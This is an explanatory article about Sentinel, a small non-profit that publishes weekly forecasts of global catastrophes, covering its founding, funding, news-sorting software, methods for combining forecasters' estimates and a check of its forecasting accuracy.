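# Sentinel: Nuño Sempere's foresight team and its weekly forecasts of global catastrophes

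## What is Sentinel, and why was it founded?

Sentinel is a small American non-profit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes and estimates how likely they are. A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm worldwide, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic. Sentinel's forecasters have used more than one million deaths in a year as a threshold. The forecaster Nuño Sempere started the project in early 2024, and the engineer Rai Sur joined him as cofounder within months. Sentinel's main product is a free newsletter, the weekly brief, whose issues are titled "Global Risks Weekly Roundup". Sentinel says that software sorts through millions of news items a week for the newsletter. A handful of forecasters then estimate the probabilities of events that might follow.

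An issue opens with a list of questions and probabilities, then goes through the week's events by region and subject. In Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), for example, the forecasters gave a 43% chance that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would be above half its pre-war level on 15 July. That figure combines their separate estimates, and they printed the range beside it, 30% to 62%. The same issue gave a 3.4% chance that more than 5,000 members of Pakistan's security forces would die in attacks during 2026, and covered an Ebola outbreak and a deadly fungus that people can catch from cats.

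Most of these events would not be catastrophes themselves, but the forecasters follow them because they could lead to one. Sentinel's main website gives as examples the invasion of Ukraine, North Korean missile tests, and a joke by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company had already built human-level AI. Sometimes the brief includes forecasts for the same kind of event at different levels of severity. In April 2026, Sempere reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* a 14% chance of a cyberattack that does more than $15 billion of damage within a year, and a 1.6% chance of one that cuts the main American share index by at least 27% within ten trading days.

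Sempere had earlier co-founded Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong tournament record, and Sentinel drew its first forecasters from it. Several of them are superforecasters, meaning that their predictions have scored among the most accurate in such tournaments. Sur came from a cryptocurrency company he had co-founded, and before that had worked at Microsoft on software for training AI models across many machines. Sentinel credits the podcast version of the brief to Sempere, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge and a forecaster who signs as belikewater. Kapur studied medicine and public health. Bilge also works on AI policy at ControlAI, a non-profit that tries to reduce the risks AI poses to humanity.

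The fullest recent account of Sentinel is a fundraising post that its founders published in November 2025 under their forum names (rai and NunoSempere 2025, in *Sentinel*). At the time they employed five part-time forecasters and paid them less than the market rate. About half of the forecasters leaned left politically and half leaned right, which the founders think gives Sentinel's warnings more weight with readers on the right.

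### The case for watching week by week

Sempere and Sur explained their reasons for Sentinel in a November 2024 funding memo. They assume, without arguing for it, that humanity will face serious threats to its survival in the coming years and decades.

They also argue that most work against such threats relies on models of the world that take a long time to test. One of their examples is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Whether that research prevents a disaster depends on how advanced AI turns out to behave, and the researchers may not learn for years that they had the wrong picture. The worst events also tend to be what they call "black swans", which are rare and hard to imagine beforehand. If both points hold, people who plan far ahead will often prepare for the wrong disaster, and many of the best chances to help will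 come during the crisis itself, when the details can be seen.

A year later, Sur and Sempere made this argument more specific by comparing Sentinel with organisations doing related work. The AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. Sur and Sempere think such reasoning has a poor record when it depends on a long chain of conditions. A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of happening as described. The founders also suggest that something outside the scenario may matter more, such as public anger over data centres' water use, which could slow AI down much as public fear stopped nuclear power in Germany, or autonomous drones that become important before language models do. They say the work of Epoch AI and METR, research groups that measure trends in AI ability, is immensely valuable in some futures and too brittle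 in many others.

This is a decent argument for spending some money on short-range monitoring, which the founders claim is underfunded, but they don't measure how wrong the long-range models have been. Forecasting black swans is also awkward, because forecasters need a question before they can give a probability, and a true black swan is an event nobody thought to ask about. The short horizon is meant to help, since there is usually something in the news to ask about a few weeks before an epidemic or a war becomes a catastrophe. The approach is much less useful for a disaster that unfolds in a day.

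Sempere and Sur then argue in the memo that large institutions react slowly. Governments and agencies plan within the limits of what is politically acceptable to say in quiet times. Those limits move a good deal in a crisis, but Sempere and Sur think they move too late. Small groups of private citizens have sometimes done better, and the founders' main example is VaccinateCA.

VaccinateCA was a volunteer effort, mostly by people from the technology industry, during the American rollout of the COVID-19 vaccines. Doses were scarce, yet clinics threw some away at the end of the day because nobody had the job of telling the public where the unused ones were. The volunteers phoned pharmacies, used software to collect county health departments' social media posts, and published what they learned. The founders say that within days, on a fraction of the budget of California's own system, they had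 a fuller and more accurate list than the official one. The volunteers then expanded the list nationwide and worked with Google to spread it. On its website, Sentinel credits them with saving thousands of lives but gives no calculation.

The case shows that volunteers can beat a government at a particular job, but this job suited volunteers unusually well because everybody knew about the pandemic, the vaccine existed, and people lacked only a list. Forecasting played no part in it, so it doesn't support tying a response team to a team of forecasters. Sempere and Sur ask whether the example carries over to larger disasters, and answer that there is too little evidence that institutions which fail in small crises do better in big ones. That may well be true, but it is an argument against relying on governments, and the case for volunteers needs its own evidence.

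Their other two examples are weaker. The charity World Central Kitchen cooked nearly four million meals in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, but this was a familiar kind of relief work done quickly, and the memo's account comes largely from the charity's own marketing. Winfried Stöcker, a German doctor, made a COVID-19 vaccine in his private laboratory in March 2020 and tried it on himself, his family and his employees. He also organised a vaccination drive without double-blind trials, which he ran until the police interrupted it. The founders concede that the vaccine may have been inferior and the legal action justified, though on balance they think otherwise. Without trials, nobody can say whether Stöcker's speed would have saved lives. The founders also picked all three examples because they admire them, and the memo doesn't count the volunteer groups that formed in 2020 and achieved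 little.

The last step is that some people predict events well over a span of months. This is the best-supported step, because tournaments score predictions against what happened and Samotsvety's members had done well in them. But people who forecast well in tournaments may not be as good at judging the early signs of catastrophe.

### From alarm to action

Sempere and Sur planned Sentinel as two teams because even a good forecast of a disaster saves lives only if someone acts on it. The foresight team would follow events, estimate the probability that they lead to catastrophe, and raise the alarm when it judged the risk high enough, though the memo doesn't specify a threshold. The emergency response team would be a reserve of volunteers with varied skills, inactive most of the time. According to Sentinel, the forecasters would alert the response team first and then the public, and would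 keep providing probabilities as the crisis developed.

The response team would first find out whether another organisation was better placed to deal with the problem. If so, the team would try to get it to act sooner by contacting the people inside it who could act. If no such organisation existed or was willing, the volunteers would do the work themselves until somebody more capable took over. In quiet periods they would practise on smaller emergencies, work out who could reach whom, and prepare things that most crises need, such as informative websites and a way to pass on donations.

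The memo contains one worked scenario, in which somebody uses AI to persuade people on a large scale for the first time. The persuader might set off a mass evacuation to distract from another operation, or use AI companions to push an ideology before an election. The founders recall that rumours of an official quarantine spread through Manhattan in the spring of 2020 without the help of AI, and suppose that far more people would have acted on the rumours if the messages had been more persuasive.

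In the scenario, the foresight team notices that AI systems are quickly becoming more persuasive, or that someone is using them in suspicious ways, and alerts the response team. AI experts on that team work out whether a program could tell the machine-made messages from ordinary ones. If it could, the team pays engineers to build it and puts it online for anyone to use. If the forecasters have spotted small trial runs, the volunteers try to identify the culprit by tracing the servers and comparing the messages with the output of well-known models. They also guess the eventual target from the language and channels used in the trials. Once the campaign is under way, they collect the arguments from people who have received them, hoping that the right piece of information will make the persuasion fail.

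The plan is at least concrete, and it is conditional at most of the points where it could fail. But several of the steps need things that volunteers rarely have. The platforms own most of the data needed to trace a network of fake accounts, and a detector is useful only if the platforms or the public adopt it while the campaign is still running. The volunteers would probably spend most of their time trying to persuade someone at a large company to look. The founders point out that any scenario they can write down is easier to imagine than the events that worry them most.

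Early sceptics said Sentinel should stick to forecasting and leave the response to others. Sempere and Sur replied that a response team in daily contact with the forecasters could start sooner, and that even one day matters a great deal when the possible loss is enormous. They also expected talented outsiders to handle new kinds of threat better than emergency professionals, who know floods and earthquakes and may dismiss anything speculative. They added that the forecasters could tell Sentinel which skills to recruit for as particular risks grew. They admitted that the response team was unproven and said they wanted to test it.

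In the autumn of 2024, when Sentinel was raising money on the funding site Manifund, a commenter there asked what procedures the response team had for acting quickly. Sur answered that it had no operational documents yet, only the forecasters' weekly reports and a shared chat workspace. Jaime Sevilla, who supported the fundraising and used the reports as a main source of news, wrote on the site that he was more cautious about rapid response.

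The test has not taken place. The memo's smallest budget was meant to provide twenty reservists and three reports on real interventions, at least small ones. In November 2025 Sur and Sempere wrote that they had given emergency response less emphasis that year for lack of money, and that the old way of running a reserve team was "unnecessarily limiting and not scalable". The track record in the same post lists forecasts, software and readers, but no emergency response by the team. Their proposals, none of which had funding, were to replace the reserve with a $130,000 alert system that anyone could join, and to add a head of emergency response at $150,000 a year, a $100,000 fund that they could spend within 24 hours, and three drills for $45,000.

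By July 2026, Sentinel described its response team on its website as "somewhat inactive". It listed nine members, including the two founders, and said it might hire someone to lead the team. Yet in the first half of that year, the United States and Iran had gone to war and the World Health Organization had declared an Ebola outbreak an international emergency. Sentinel's weekly brief followed both closely.

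Sentinel has become the organisation that the sceptics recommended because it lacked money, not because they had won the argument. Sur and Sempere still hold that much of its value depends on what people do with its forecasts in a catastrophe. For now, those people are its readers. The founders hope to earn influence by publishing good material, so that well-connected people pass it on and believe a warning when one comes.

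### Money and readers

Sentinel began with $10,000, which Sempere raised through Manifund in March 2024 to test the idea with a first group of forecasters and about five reservists. By July it had another $85,000 from a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse). In the memo, the founders then asked for an annual budget of $345,800, $544,700 or $851,500. The smallest budget included $50,000 each for forecasting and emergency response.

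Sur and Sempere reported in November 2025 that Sentinel was spending about $300,000 a year, of which roughly $85,000 went to the forecasters. It had about $700,000 towards a budget of about $1.6 million, and that $700,000 would last a little over two years at the existing rate. By then Sentinel was a registered charity and had just hired a junior developer at $3,000 a month.

Readership had grown faster than the budget, from 552 newsletter subscribers in November 2024 to 3,936 a year later. The organisation's Twitter account had 21,900 followers. The newsletter is free, but 39 subscribers paid a total of $26,100 a year, or about $670 each. The founders say their readers include people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the US government. A small audience with some influential members fits their strategy, but they do not report any decision that a reader made because of a forecast.

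The founders estimate that with the full $1.6 million, Sentinel would lower existential risk by 3.5 basis points, or 0.035 percentage points, with a range from 0.4 to 11. They compare this with a benchmark of $20 million per basis point, equivalent to spending $20 billion to remove a 10% risk, and by that measure Sentinel looks very cheap. They warn that they may be too optimistic about their own project. The estimate also assumes a fully funded Sentinel that includes emergency response, while the Sentinel of 2026 is mainly a team of forecasters with a newsletter. The brief was still coming out weekly in mid-2026, with issue 26 appearing around 29 June.

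## How does Sentinel turn a week's news into probabilities?

Sempere has published code for the software that sorts the news. How the forecasters then arrive at their probabilities is much less well documented.

### Collecting and sorting the news

Nuño Sempere recalls in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that the first version of the software searched the news continuously for certain keywords, passed what it found to a language model, and emailed the forecasters when the model rated an item urgent enough. He describes this version as overwhelming.

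Its successor looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for early signs of them. NunoSempere's *Eye of Sauron*, the public page for the code, lists the main sources as Google News, GDELT (a global database of news reports), a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's current events page. The program also reads CNN, the technology forum Hacker News, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's feed of presidential actions. Language models filter the items, and the software groups similar ones together. A person then reviews the rest in a plain text window, where they can read a summary, dismiss a whole group at once, or hide every item that contains a given word. The forecasters discuss the items that remain.

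Sentinel takes in millions of items a week, so it needs an automatic filter. But forecasters may never see a story that the models discard, and Sentinel gives no figure for how often the models discard something important. A model used to screen for signs of mass death could easily miss the start of a disaster that nobody has imagined.

Social media needs its own software because it consists of many small sources. In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere wrote that they hoped to follow about 100,000 of Reddit's discussion forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and social unrest. They estimated that even a shallow reading would cost about 50 cents per forum, or $50,000 for all of them, when they were spending around $500 a month on such services. Their solution was to have a cheap model read everything first and to use expensive models only on what it picked out.

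Some of this intermediate material is public. In the April 2026 issue, Sempere linked to pages with output from the Twitter and Reddit monitoring, including a Reddit page for threats from AI. The pages don't show why the forecasters took up one item and ignored another.

### From discussion to estimates

Sempere ran the forecasting team for a few weeks, then handed it over to its members so that a different forecaster could lead it each week. Someone has to turn the news into questions with a deadline and a clear test, and the choice of question affects how useful the answer is. In 2026 the forecasters estimated the chance that the American government's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" would be reversed by the end of 2027. A reader objected that the uncertainty would do damage long before then, and that a deadline of about two months would be better. Sentinel agreed that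 Anthropic had to be proved right quickly for that to matter.

The probability also depends on how the event is defined. In April 2026 the forecasters gave a 55% chance that ships would pass freely through the Strait of Hormuz for more than a month by 3 November. Sempere explained that they would not count the strait as free if Iran reopened it but made ships use its "toll booth". With a looser definition, they would presumably have given a higher probability.

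Forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often such events have happened before, and adjust it for what is different now. The clearest published example comes from October 2024, when Samotsvety estimated the chance that various disasters would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. It counted four natural pandemics that deadly in the previous century. Four in 100 years is 4% a year, which gives 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%, over a decade. The 1918 influenza fell just outside that window, and starting the count early enough to include it would raise the figure to about 38%.

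The forecasters then considered what had changed. Medicine had improved and the world had learned something from COVID-19, but the public might be less willing to accept restrictions next time, and bird flu was spreading. All six who answered gave estimates below the base rate, between 10% and 30%, and their aggregate was 22%.

The weekly brief usually includes only a sentence or two of such reasoning. For the April question about a cyberattack that does more than $15 billion of damage, the forecasters cited three email worms of the early 2000s (Mydoom, Klez and Sobig) as past attacks on that scale. They also revisit old questions as news comes in. Between March and August 2025, they raised their estimate of the chance of a famine in Gaza by the end of the year from 18% to 41%.

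In its accounts of the process, Sentinel doesn't say whether its forecasters write down their estimates before or after they talk. The order matters because people tend to move their estimates towards a number they have heard from a colleague. Some formal methods for expert panels therefore start with private estimates, followed by a discussion and a second round of private estimates. If Sentinel's forecasters talk first, close agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

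The brief also doesn't state how many people answered each question. Sentinel listed five people on the foresight team in July 2026, the same number as in November 2025, so five is a reasonable guess at the maximum for a typical question. When a reader asked in 2026 whether the forecasts came only from an issue's four authors, Sentinel did not answer.

### What "20% (5% to 40%)" means

In April 2026 the forecasters gave a "20% (5% to 40%)" chance that the United States and Iran would still be fighting on 3 November. Readers had been unsure how to interpret such figures, and one had thought they might come from prediction markets. Sentinel replied that they come from its own forecasters. The first number is the geometric mean of their estimates, and the numbers in brackets are the lowest and highest.

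A range of 5% to 40% therefore means that one forecaster said 5%, one said 40%, and everyone else was somewhere in between. It is not a confidence interval with a 90% chance of containing the true probability. A single unusual opinion can stretch the range a long way, and adding forecasters can only widen it or leave it unchanged.

Readers would learn more from the range if they knew how many people answered. Assuming Sentinel combines odds, as the next example suggests, the middle three forecasts must have averaged about 23% if five people answered, and the middle forecast must have been about 31% if only three did.

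The same issue shows how confusing a summary of summaries can be. The forecasters estimated the 95th percentile for cyberattack damage within a year, meaning the amount they thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. The brief gives an aggregate of $78 billion, "with the median at $100B". Read literally, this is impossible, because the median of a distribution can't be higher than its 95th percentile. The $100 billion is probably the median of the forecasters' individual estimates.

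### Combining six estimates

Samotsvety published the individual estimates from its 2024 exercise, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Seven forecasters took part, including Sempere, Kapur and Bilge, though no entry lists more than six estimates. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the estimates were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The forecasters disagreed partly about how likely superintelligence was within the decade.

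The simplest way to combine the six numbers is to add them up and divide by six. This arithmetic mean is 17.3%. The geometric mean, which is the sixth root of their product, is 8.7%.

The third method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% becomes 0.10/0.90, or 0.111. In the order above, the six odds are 0.111, 0.0101, 0.667, 0.190, 0.0204 and 0.538. Their product is about 0.00000157, and the sixth root of that is 0.108. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability, which here is 0.108/1.108, or 9.7%.

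The published aggregate is 9.7%, so Samotsvety must have used odds. The introduction also mentions the geometric mean of the odds, but the label on the entry describes a geometric mean of probabilities. The figures for war are also slightly inconsistent. The entry lists five estimates and an aggregate of 25%, while the summary table has an aggregate of 23% and a lowest estimate of 18%, which the entry omits. Adding 18% as a sixth estimate produces 23%, so somebody probably answered late and Samotsvety updated only the table.

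In its 2026 reply, Sentinel mentions a "geometric mean" but doesn't specify whether it averages probabilities or odds. The choice hardly matters for rare events, but it does for likely ones. If two forecasters give 60% and 98%, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 77%, while the geometric mean of the odds converts to a probability of 90%.

The choice between arithmetic and geometric means matters most when one forecaster's estimate is close to zero. The table shows how the AI aggregate would change if the forecaster who said 1% had given a lower number and the other five estimates had stayed the same.

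| Method | Lowest estimate 1% | Lowest estimate 0.1% | Lowest estimate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 17.3% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 8.7% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 6.8% | 4.8% |

With either geometric mean, one very confident sceptic can halve the result, and an estimate of exactly zero would make it zero whatever the others said. Samotsvety's forecasters knew this. When they estimated the chance that we live in a computer simulation and that somebody shuts it down, three of them said 0.1%, 1% and 3%, and the fourth said less than 0.001%. One comment on the question reads, "I will add more zeros. What are you gonna do about it?" The published aggregate was 0.13%, which treats the fourth estimate as exactly 0.001%. Adding three more zeros to that estimate would have cut the aggregate to 0.02%, though nobody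 can really tell 0.001% from 0.000001% on such a question.

This sensitivity is sometimes useful. A forecaster who says 0.1% when colleagues say 10% may know something they don't, such as that the parliament that would have to vote is in recess for the summer. The arithmetic mean barely changes if that forecast drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, although 0.01% is a much stronger claim.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds also gives more consistent results than the other two methods. The geometric mean of the six probabilities is 8.7% that the AI catastrophe happens and 81.2% that it doesn't, which add up to only 89.9%. With odds, the two add up to 100%. If all six forecasters read a report that doubles their odds, the aggregate odds double as well, and the answer is 17.7% whether the forecasters update before or after combining. With the arithmetic mean, it is 26.8% if they update first and 29.5%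 if they combine first.

The geometric methods have been slightly more accurate in the past. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with every forecaster counted equally, the average squared error was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.128 for the geometric mean of probabilities. The geometric mean of probabilities may have done well because it produces lower estimates, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate how often things happen. The crowds on Metaculus are also much larger than Sentinel's team, so the results may not carry over.

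The case for the arithmetic mean depends on why the forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%, and a listener who doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is the correct probability. The geometric mean makes more sense when each forecaster has already weighed the others' arguments and still holds a piece of the evidence.

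Sentinel's forecasters talk to each other, so averaging their odds is a sensible default for questions about elections or ceasefires. This method is harder to defend for the AI question, because forecasters at 1% and 40% probably understand the world differently, and the arithmetic mean of their probabilities is nearly twice the published figure. Since Sentinel exists to warn people, it should at least publish both figures.

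No formula that uses only the final numbers can be right every time. Suppose three people each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the king wins. The first two look at their own cards, and each says that the third person has a 50% chance of winning. Any average of their forecasts is 50%. But either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so the third person must have it, and the right answer is 100%. In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) point out more generally that several well-calibrated forecasts can together contain information that no single forecaster has. They look for the best result that a decision-maker can guarantee without knowing how the experts' information overlaps. A simpler way for Sentinel to help its readers would be to print all the estimates, which would take one extra line for five forecasters.

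### Forecasts with an "if"

Some questions are conditional, meaning the forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. In February 2026 Sentinel published a 79% chance that the United States would strike Iran by the end of June. The forecasters gave a 78% chance that, if it did, 30 consecutive days would have passed without American strikes as of 3 November. Multiplying the two gives a 62% chance of a strike followed by such a pause.

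A pair of conditional forecasts can also show how much an event matters. In April 2026 Virginia joined the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, whose member states promise their Electoral College votes to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The compact takes effect once its members control 270 votes, and they had 222. Sempere reported a 12.5% chance that it would reach 270 by November 2028. The forecasters put the chance of an American civil war by 2030 at 2% (0.5% to 7%) if the compact reached 270 and was still in effect, and at 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%) if it did not.

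The aggregates barely differ, but one forecaster went from 2.5% without the compact to 7% with it, a change the brief highlighted in bold. If five people answered and Sentinel combined their odds, this change alone would lift the aggregate from 1.6% to 2%, so the other four may hardly have moved on average. Readers could not have seen this from the ranges alone, because the 3.5% at the top of the second range came from another forecaster.

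Even the full gap does not show that the compact would cause a war, because a country in which enough states had joined might already be more divided for other reasons. The compact also had at most a 12.5% chance of taking effect, so a gap of 0.4 percentage points adds at most 0.05 points to the overall risk of civil war.

### The coloured marks

Sentinel starts each issue's title with a coloured mark. In August 2025 the team said green meant that it saw no signs of a global catastrophe in the short term. Issues in November 2025 had green squares, and the April 2026 issue had a yellow circle. When readers asked in 2026 what yellow meant and whether Iran was the reason, Sentinel confirmed that it was, conceded that the codes were "a bit undefined", and said it made sense to be a bit more alert that week.

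Readers can see from a mark like this that the team is more worried than usual, but they can't tell how much more or check afterwards whether the worry was justified. A usable scale would tie each colour to a probability of a stated event within a stated time. For example, Samotsvety's 23% chance over the decade of a war that kills more than a million people in a year works out at about 0.2% a month if the risk is spread evenly. Green could mean that the forecasters' estimate for the coming month is close to that normal level, yellow that it is five times higher, and red that it has passed 5%.

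Sentinel would also need to tell readers what to do at each level of the scale. This would be more urgent if it built the alert system that rai and NunoSempere proposed, which would text and call people. Someone who gets a call at night needs to know whether yellow means they should read the news in the morning or leave the city.

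## How accurate have Sentinel's forecasts been?

Most of the public evidence about Sentinel's accuracy comes from tournaments that its forecasters entered before Sentinel was founded. The weekly brief contains hundreds of forecasts, and many of their deadlines have passed, but readers have to score most of them on their own.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by saying 50% every time. The score also depends on the questions, since a forecaster who gives 1% to a hundred very unlikely events will look almost perfect.

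A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

### Tournament records

Samotsvety became known through CSET-Foretell, a tournament on technology and security that a Georgetown University research centre started in 2020 and that later became INFER. Samotsvety reports that it won the 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the second-best team. In 2021 it won again with −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for a group of "Pro Forecasters".

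A relative score compares a forecaster's Brier scores with those of the typical participant on the same questions, so a negative number means better than typical. This removes much of the advantage of picking easy questions. The scores add up across questions. Even on the widest Brier scale, from 0 to 2, an average difference could never be below −2, so −3.259 must be a total. A team that answers more questions can therefore build a bigger lead, so Samotsvety was not necessarily 3.7 times as good as the runner-up in 2021. Still, winning two seasons in a row by wide margins is hard to explain by luck.

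The winning team was Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, of whom only Sempere is listed on Sentinel's team. Samotsvety's summary lists the three as finishing fifth, sixth and seventh individually in 2020, but Lifland's own entry has him first in both seasons. For 2021, the summary lists four individual places for a team of three. The tournament's own pages require an account, so most readers have only this summary.

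The other Sentinel forecasters have records on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site uses the 0-to-2 scale, so its scores need halving to be comparable with the other Brier scores here. These figures are from profiles last updated in May 2023.

| Forecaster | Brier score (0 to 2) | Median score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
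| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 |
| belikewater | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 |

The ratio is the most useful column. Kapur has the worst raw score of the four, but he answered the hardest questions and beat the median by more than belikewater did. He also came fourth in a forecasting tournament on COVID-19, a subject closer to Sentinel's purpose than most questions on these sites.

All four were clearly better than the median, but their advantage at Sentinel may be smaller. Samotsvety recruited people with good records, and good records are partly luck, which won't repeat. Good Judgment Open also averages a forecaster's score over the days a question is open, so people who update their forecasts regularly beat people who answer only once. Sentinel usually publishes an estimate once and moves on to the next week's news, so its forecasters lose part of the benefit of regular updating, and a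 reader who finds a two-month-old estimate gets none of that benefit.

### Sentinel's own calibration

Readers of the brief asked in 2026 whether Sentinel had enough resolved forecasts to publish calibration figures, and said they would like to see them regularly. Sempere replied that it did, linked to a note he had posted on Substack, and offered to mention it in the next newsletter. None of the seven issues from 9 March to 20 April 2026 includes calibration figures, the number of forecasts Sentinel has scored or an explanation of how it chose them.

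The brief sometimes reports how a forecast turned out. After Hungary's election in April 2026, Sempere reminded readers that the team had given Viktor Orbán a 56% chance of losing, and he lost. The same issue corrected an error in an AI forecast from the week before. These reports help, but readers need the complete list of forecasts, because people naturally remember the successes. Sentinel's best-known success may be its February 2026 forecast of a 79% chance that the United States would strike Iran. The strike came before the end of the month, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.04. The forecast was useful to anyone who acted on it, but a single success chosen afterwards is almost no evidence of calibration.

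Other organisations have published fuller records of their accuracy. For example, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) covers forecasts that staff at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made about their own grants. It reports the number of forecasts, their calibration and their Brier scores, and discusses possible sources of bias. Sentinel already has questions with dates and probabilities, so it could do the same with a spreadsheet and a few days' work.

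### A check of eleven forecasts

Outsiders can easily score some of Sentinel's forecasts. *Gaza ceasefire agreed, Trump threatens 100% tariffs on China, OpenAI subpoena controversy* (2025) gave a 55% chance that Israeli military activity would cause fewer than 150 deaths in Gaza over the next six months. Gaza's media office counted 38 deaths by the following week, and the total passed 150 within weeks. *CIA authorized to operate in Venezuela, Trump walks back China tariff threat* (2025) gave an 89% chance that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would meet by early November. They met in South Korea on 30 October.

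The table adds nine forecasts from six issues of 2026. All eleven forecasts are on yes-or-no questions about topics other than AI. Their deadlines had passed by early December 2026, and later issues or well-known events make the outcomes clear. The eleven are not a complete list or a random sample.

| Date of brief | Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Oct 2025 | Fewer than 150 deaths in Gaza from Israeli military activity in six months | 55% | No | 0.303 |
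| 20 Oct 2025 | Trump and Xi meet by early November | 89% | Yes | 0.012 |
| 9 Mar 2026 | Hormuz traffic back to 75% of its pre-war level before April | 39% | No | 0.152 |
| 9 Mar 2026 | China invades any territory held by Taiwan before July | 0.8% | No | 0.000 |
| 9 Mar 2026 | China launches a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before July | 0.5% | No | 0.000 |
| 16 Mar 2026 | US tries to seize Kharg Island's oil facilities, or strikes them heavily, before 15 April | 42% | No | 0.176 |
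| 16 Mar 2026 | Ten or more desalination plants in the Middle East attacked by 15 April | 11% | No | 0.012 |
| 6 Apr 2026 | Orbán's party, Fidesz, wins the Hungarian election | 44% | No | 0.194 |
| 13 Apr 2026 | Trump permanently out of office before December | 6.7% | No | 0.004 |
| 20 Apr 2026 | Democrats win the US Senate | 41% | Yes | 0.348 |
| 29 Jun 2026 | Hormuz traffic above 50% of its pre-war level on 15 July | 43% | No | 0.185 |

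The forecasts' average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.126, about half of what a person would get by always saying 50%. But three of the forecasts were below 10%, and nearly anyone would have scored well on those. Without them the average is 0.173. Someone who knew only that two of the remaining eight events would happen, and so gave each 25%, would have scored 0.188. On this sample, the forecasters did a bit better than a good base rate, mostly because of their forecasts on the Trump–Xi meeting and the desalination plants.

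The eleven probabilities add up to 3.7, so a well-calibrated team would expect three or four of the events to happen, and two did. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation is about 1.3, so the gap could easily be luck. Only one of the six events with forecasts between 39% and 55% happened, but a perfectly calibrated team would see one or none happen about 17% of the time. An outsider would need a hundred or more such questions to judge with any confidence whether events that Sentinel gives a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

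These questions aren't independent either. Both Hormuz forecasts in the table were too optimistic. The World Economic Forum's *Iran-US war and other geopolitical stories to know this month* reports that traffic through the strait fell to ten vessels a day in July, compared with about 130 before the war. In March the forecasters also gave a 61% chance that traffic would be back to 75% before May, but the strait was still largely closed on 20 April. One wrong belief about how quickly Iran would give way could explain all three misses.

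An aggregate can also hide large differences within the team. On the Senate question, individual estimates ranged from 10%, which scored 0.81, to 63%, which scored 0.14. Printing every estimate would show whether the same forecasters are consistently right, in which case Sentinel could give their views more weight.

Comparing Sentinel's average with a figure from elsewhere is not very informative, because the questions differ and even the figure for a single site can vary considerably. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, a 2023 analysis, gave the Metaculus community an overall score of 0.126, coincidentally the same as Sentinel's average. A reader who later checked the site's own track record for roughly the same period got 0.092. The fair test would be to ask another group Sentinel's questions on the same day.

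### Questions that are hard to settle

The table omits some forecasts because whether they came true depends on how their wording is interpreted. On 6 April 2026, the forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States and Israel would end hostilities against Iran by 21 April. The next day, the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire. By 20 April, American forces were blockading Iranian ports and had seized an Iranian cargo ship. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if the ceasefire counts as an end to hostilities and 0.04 if it doesn't.

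Three weeks earlier, the forecasters had asked a better version of the question. They estimated when the United States would stop major military operations against Iran for at least a week. Their aggregate was 19 April, with a range from 28 March to 10 May. The ceasefire began on 7 April and lasted at least a week, so their aggregate was 12 days late.

The scores of low-probability forecasts are the most sensitive to wording. In October 2025, after an explosion at an ammunition factory and a fire at an oil refinery, the forecasters put the chance of a third fire or explosion at an American energy or defence facility by the end of the month at 7.2%. Sentinel didn't specify how big the fire had to be, and noted in the same issue that such incidents are fairly frequent. If a small refinery fire counted, this one forecast would score 0.86 and raise the average in the table from 0.126 to 0.187.

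One useful test, which can be applied before the outcome is known, is to measure how much a forecast changes. On 23 March 2026 the forecasters gave a 37% chance that the United States would put at least 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July. A week later they said 66%, and a week after that 39%. If forecasters respond correctly to news, the squares of all the changes in a forecast, including the last step to 0 or 1, should add up on average to p(1 − p), where p is the first estimate. Here that is 0.37 × 0.63, or 0.23. The first two changes alone add up to 0.16, with almost three months left. A single question can exceed its average without anyone making a mistake, and war news changes quickly. But if many of Sentinel's forecasts moved like this, it would mean that the forecasters were overreacting to the week's headlines, which is a danger for a weekly newsletter.

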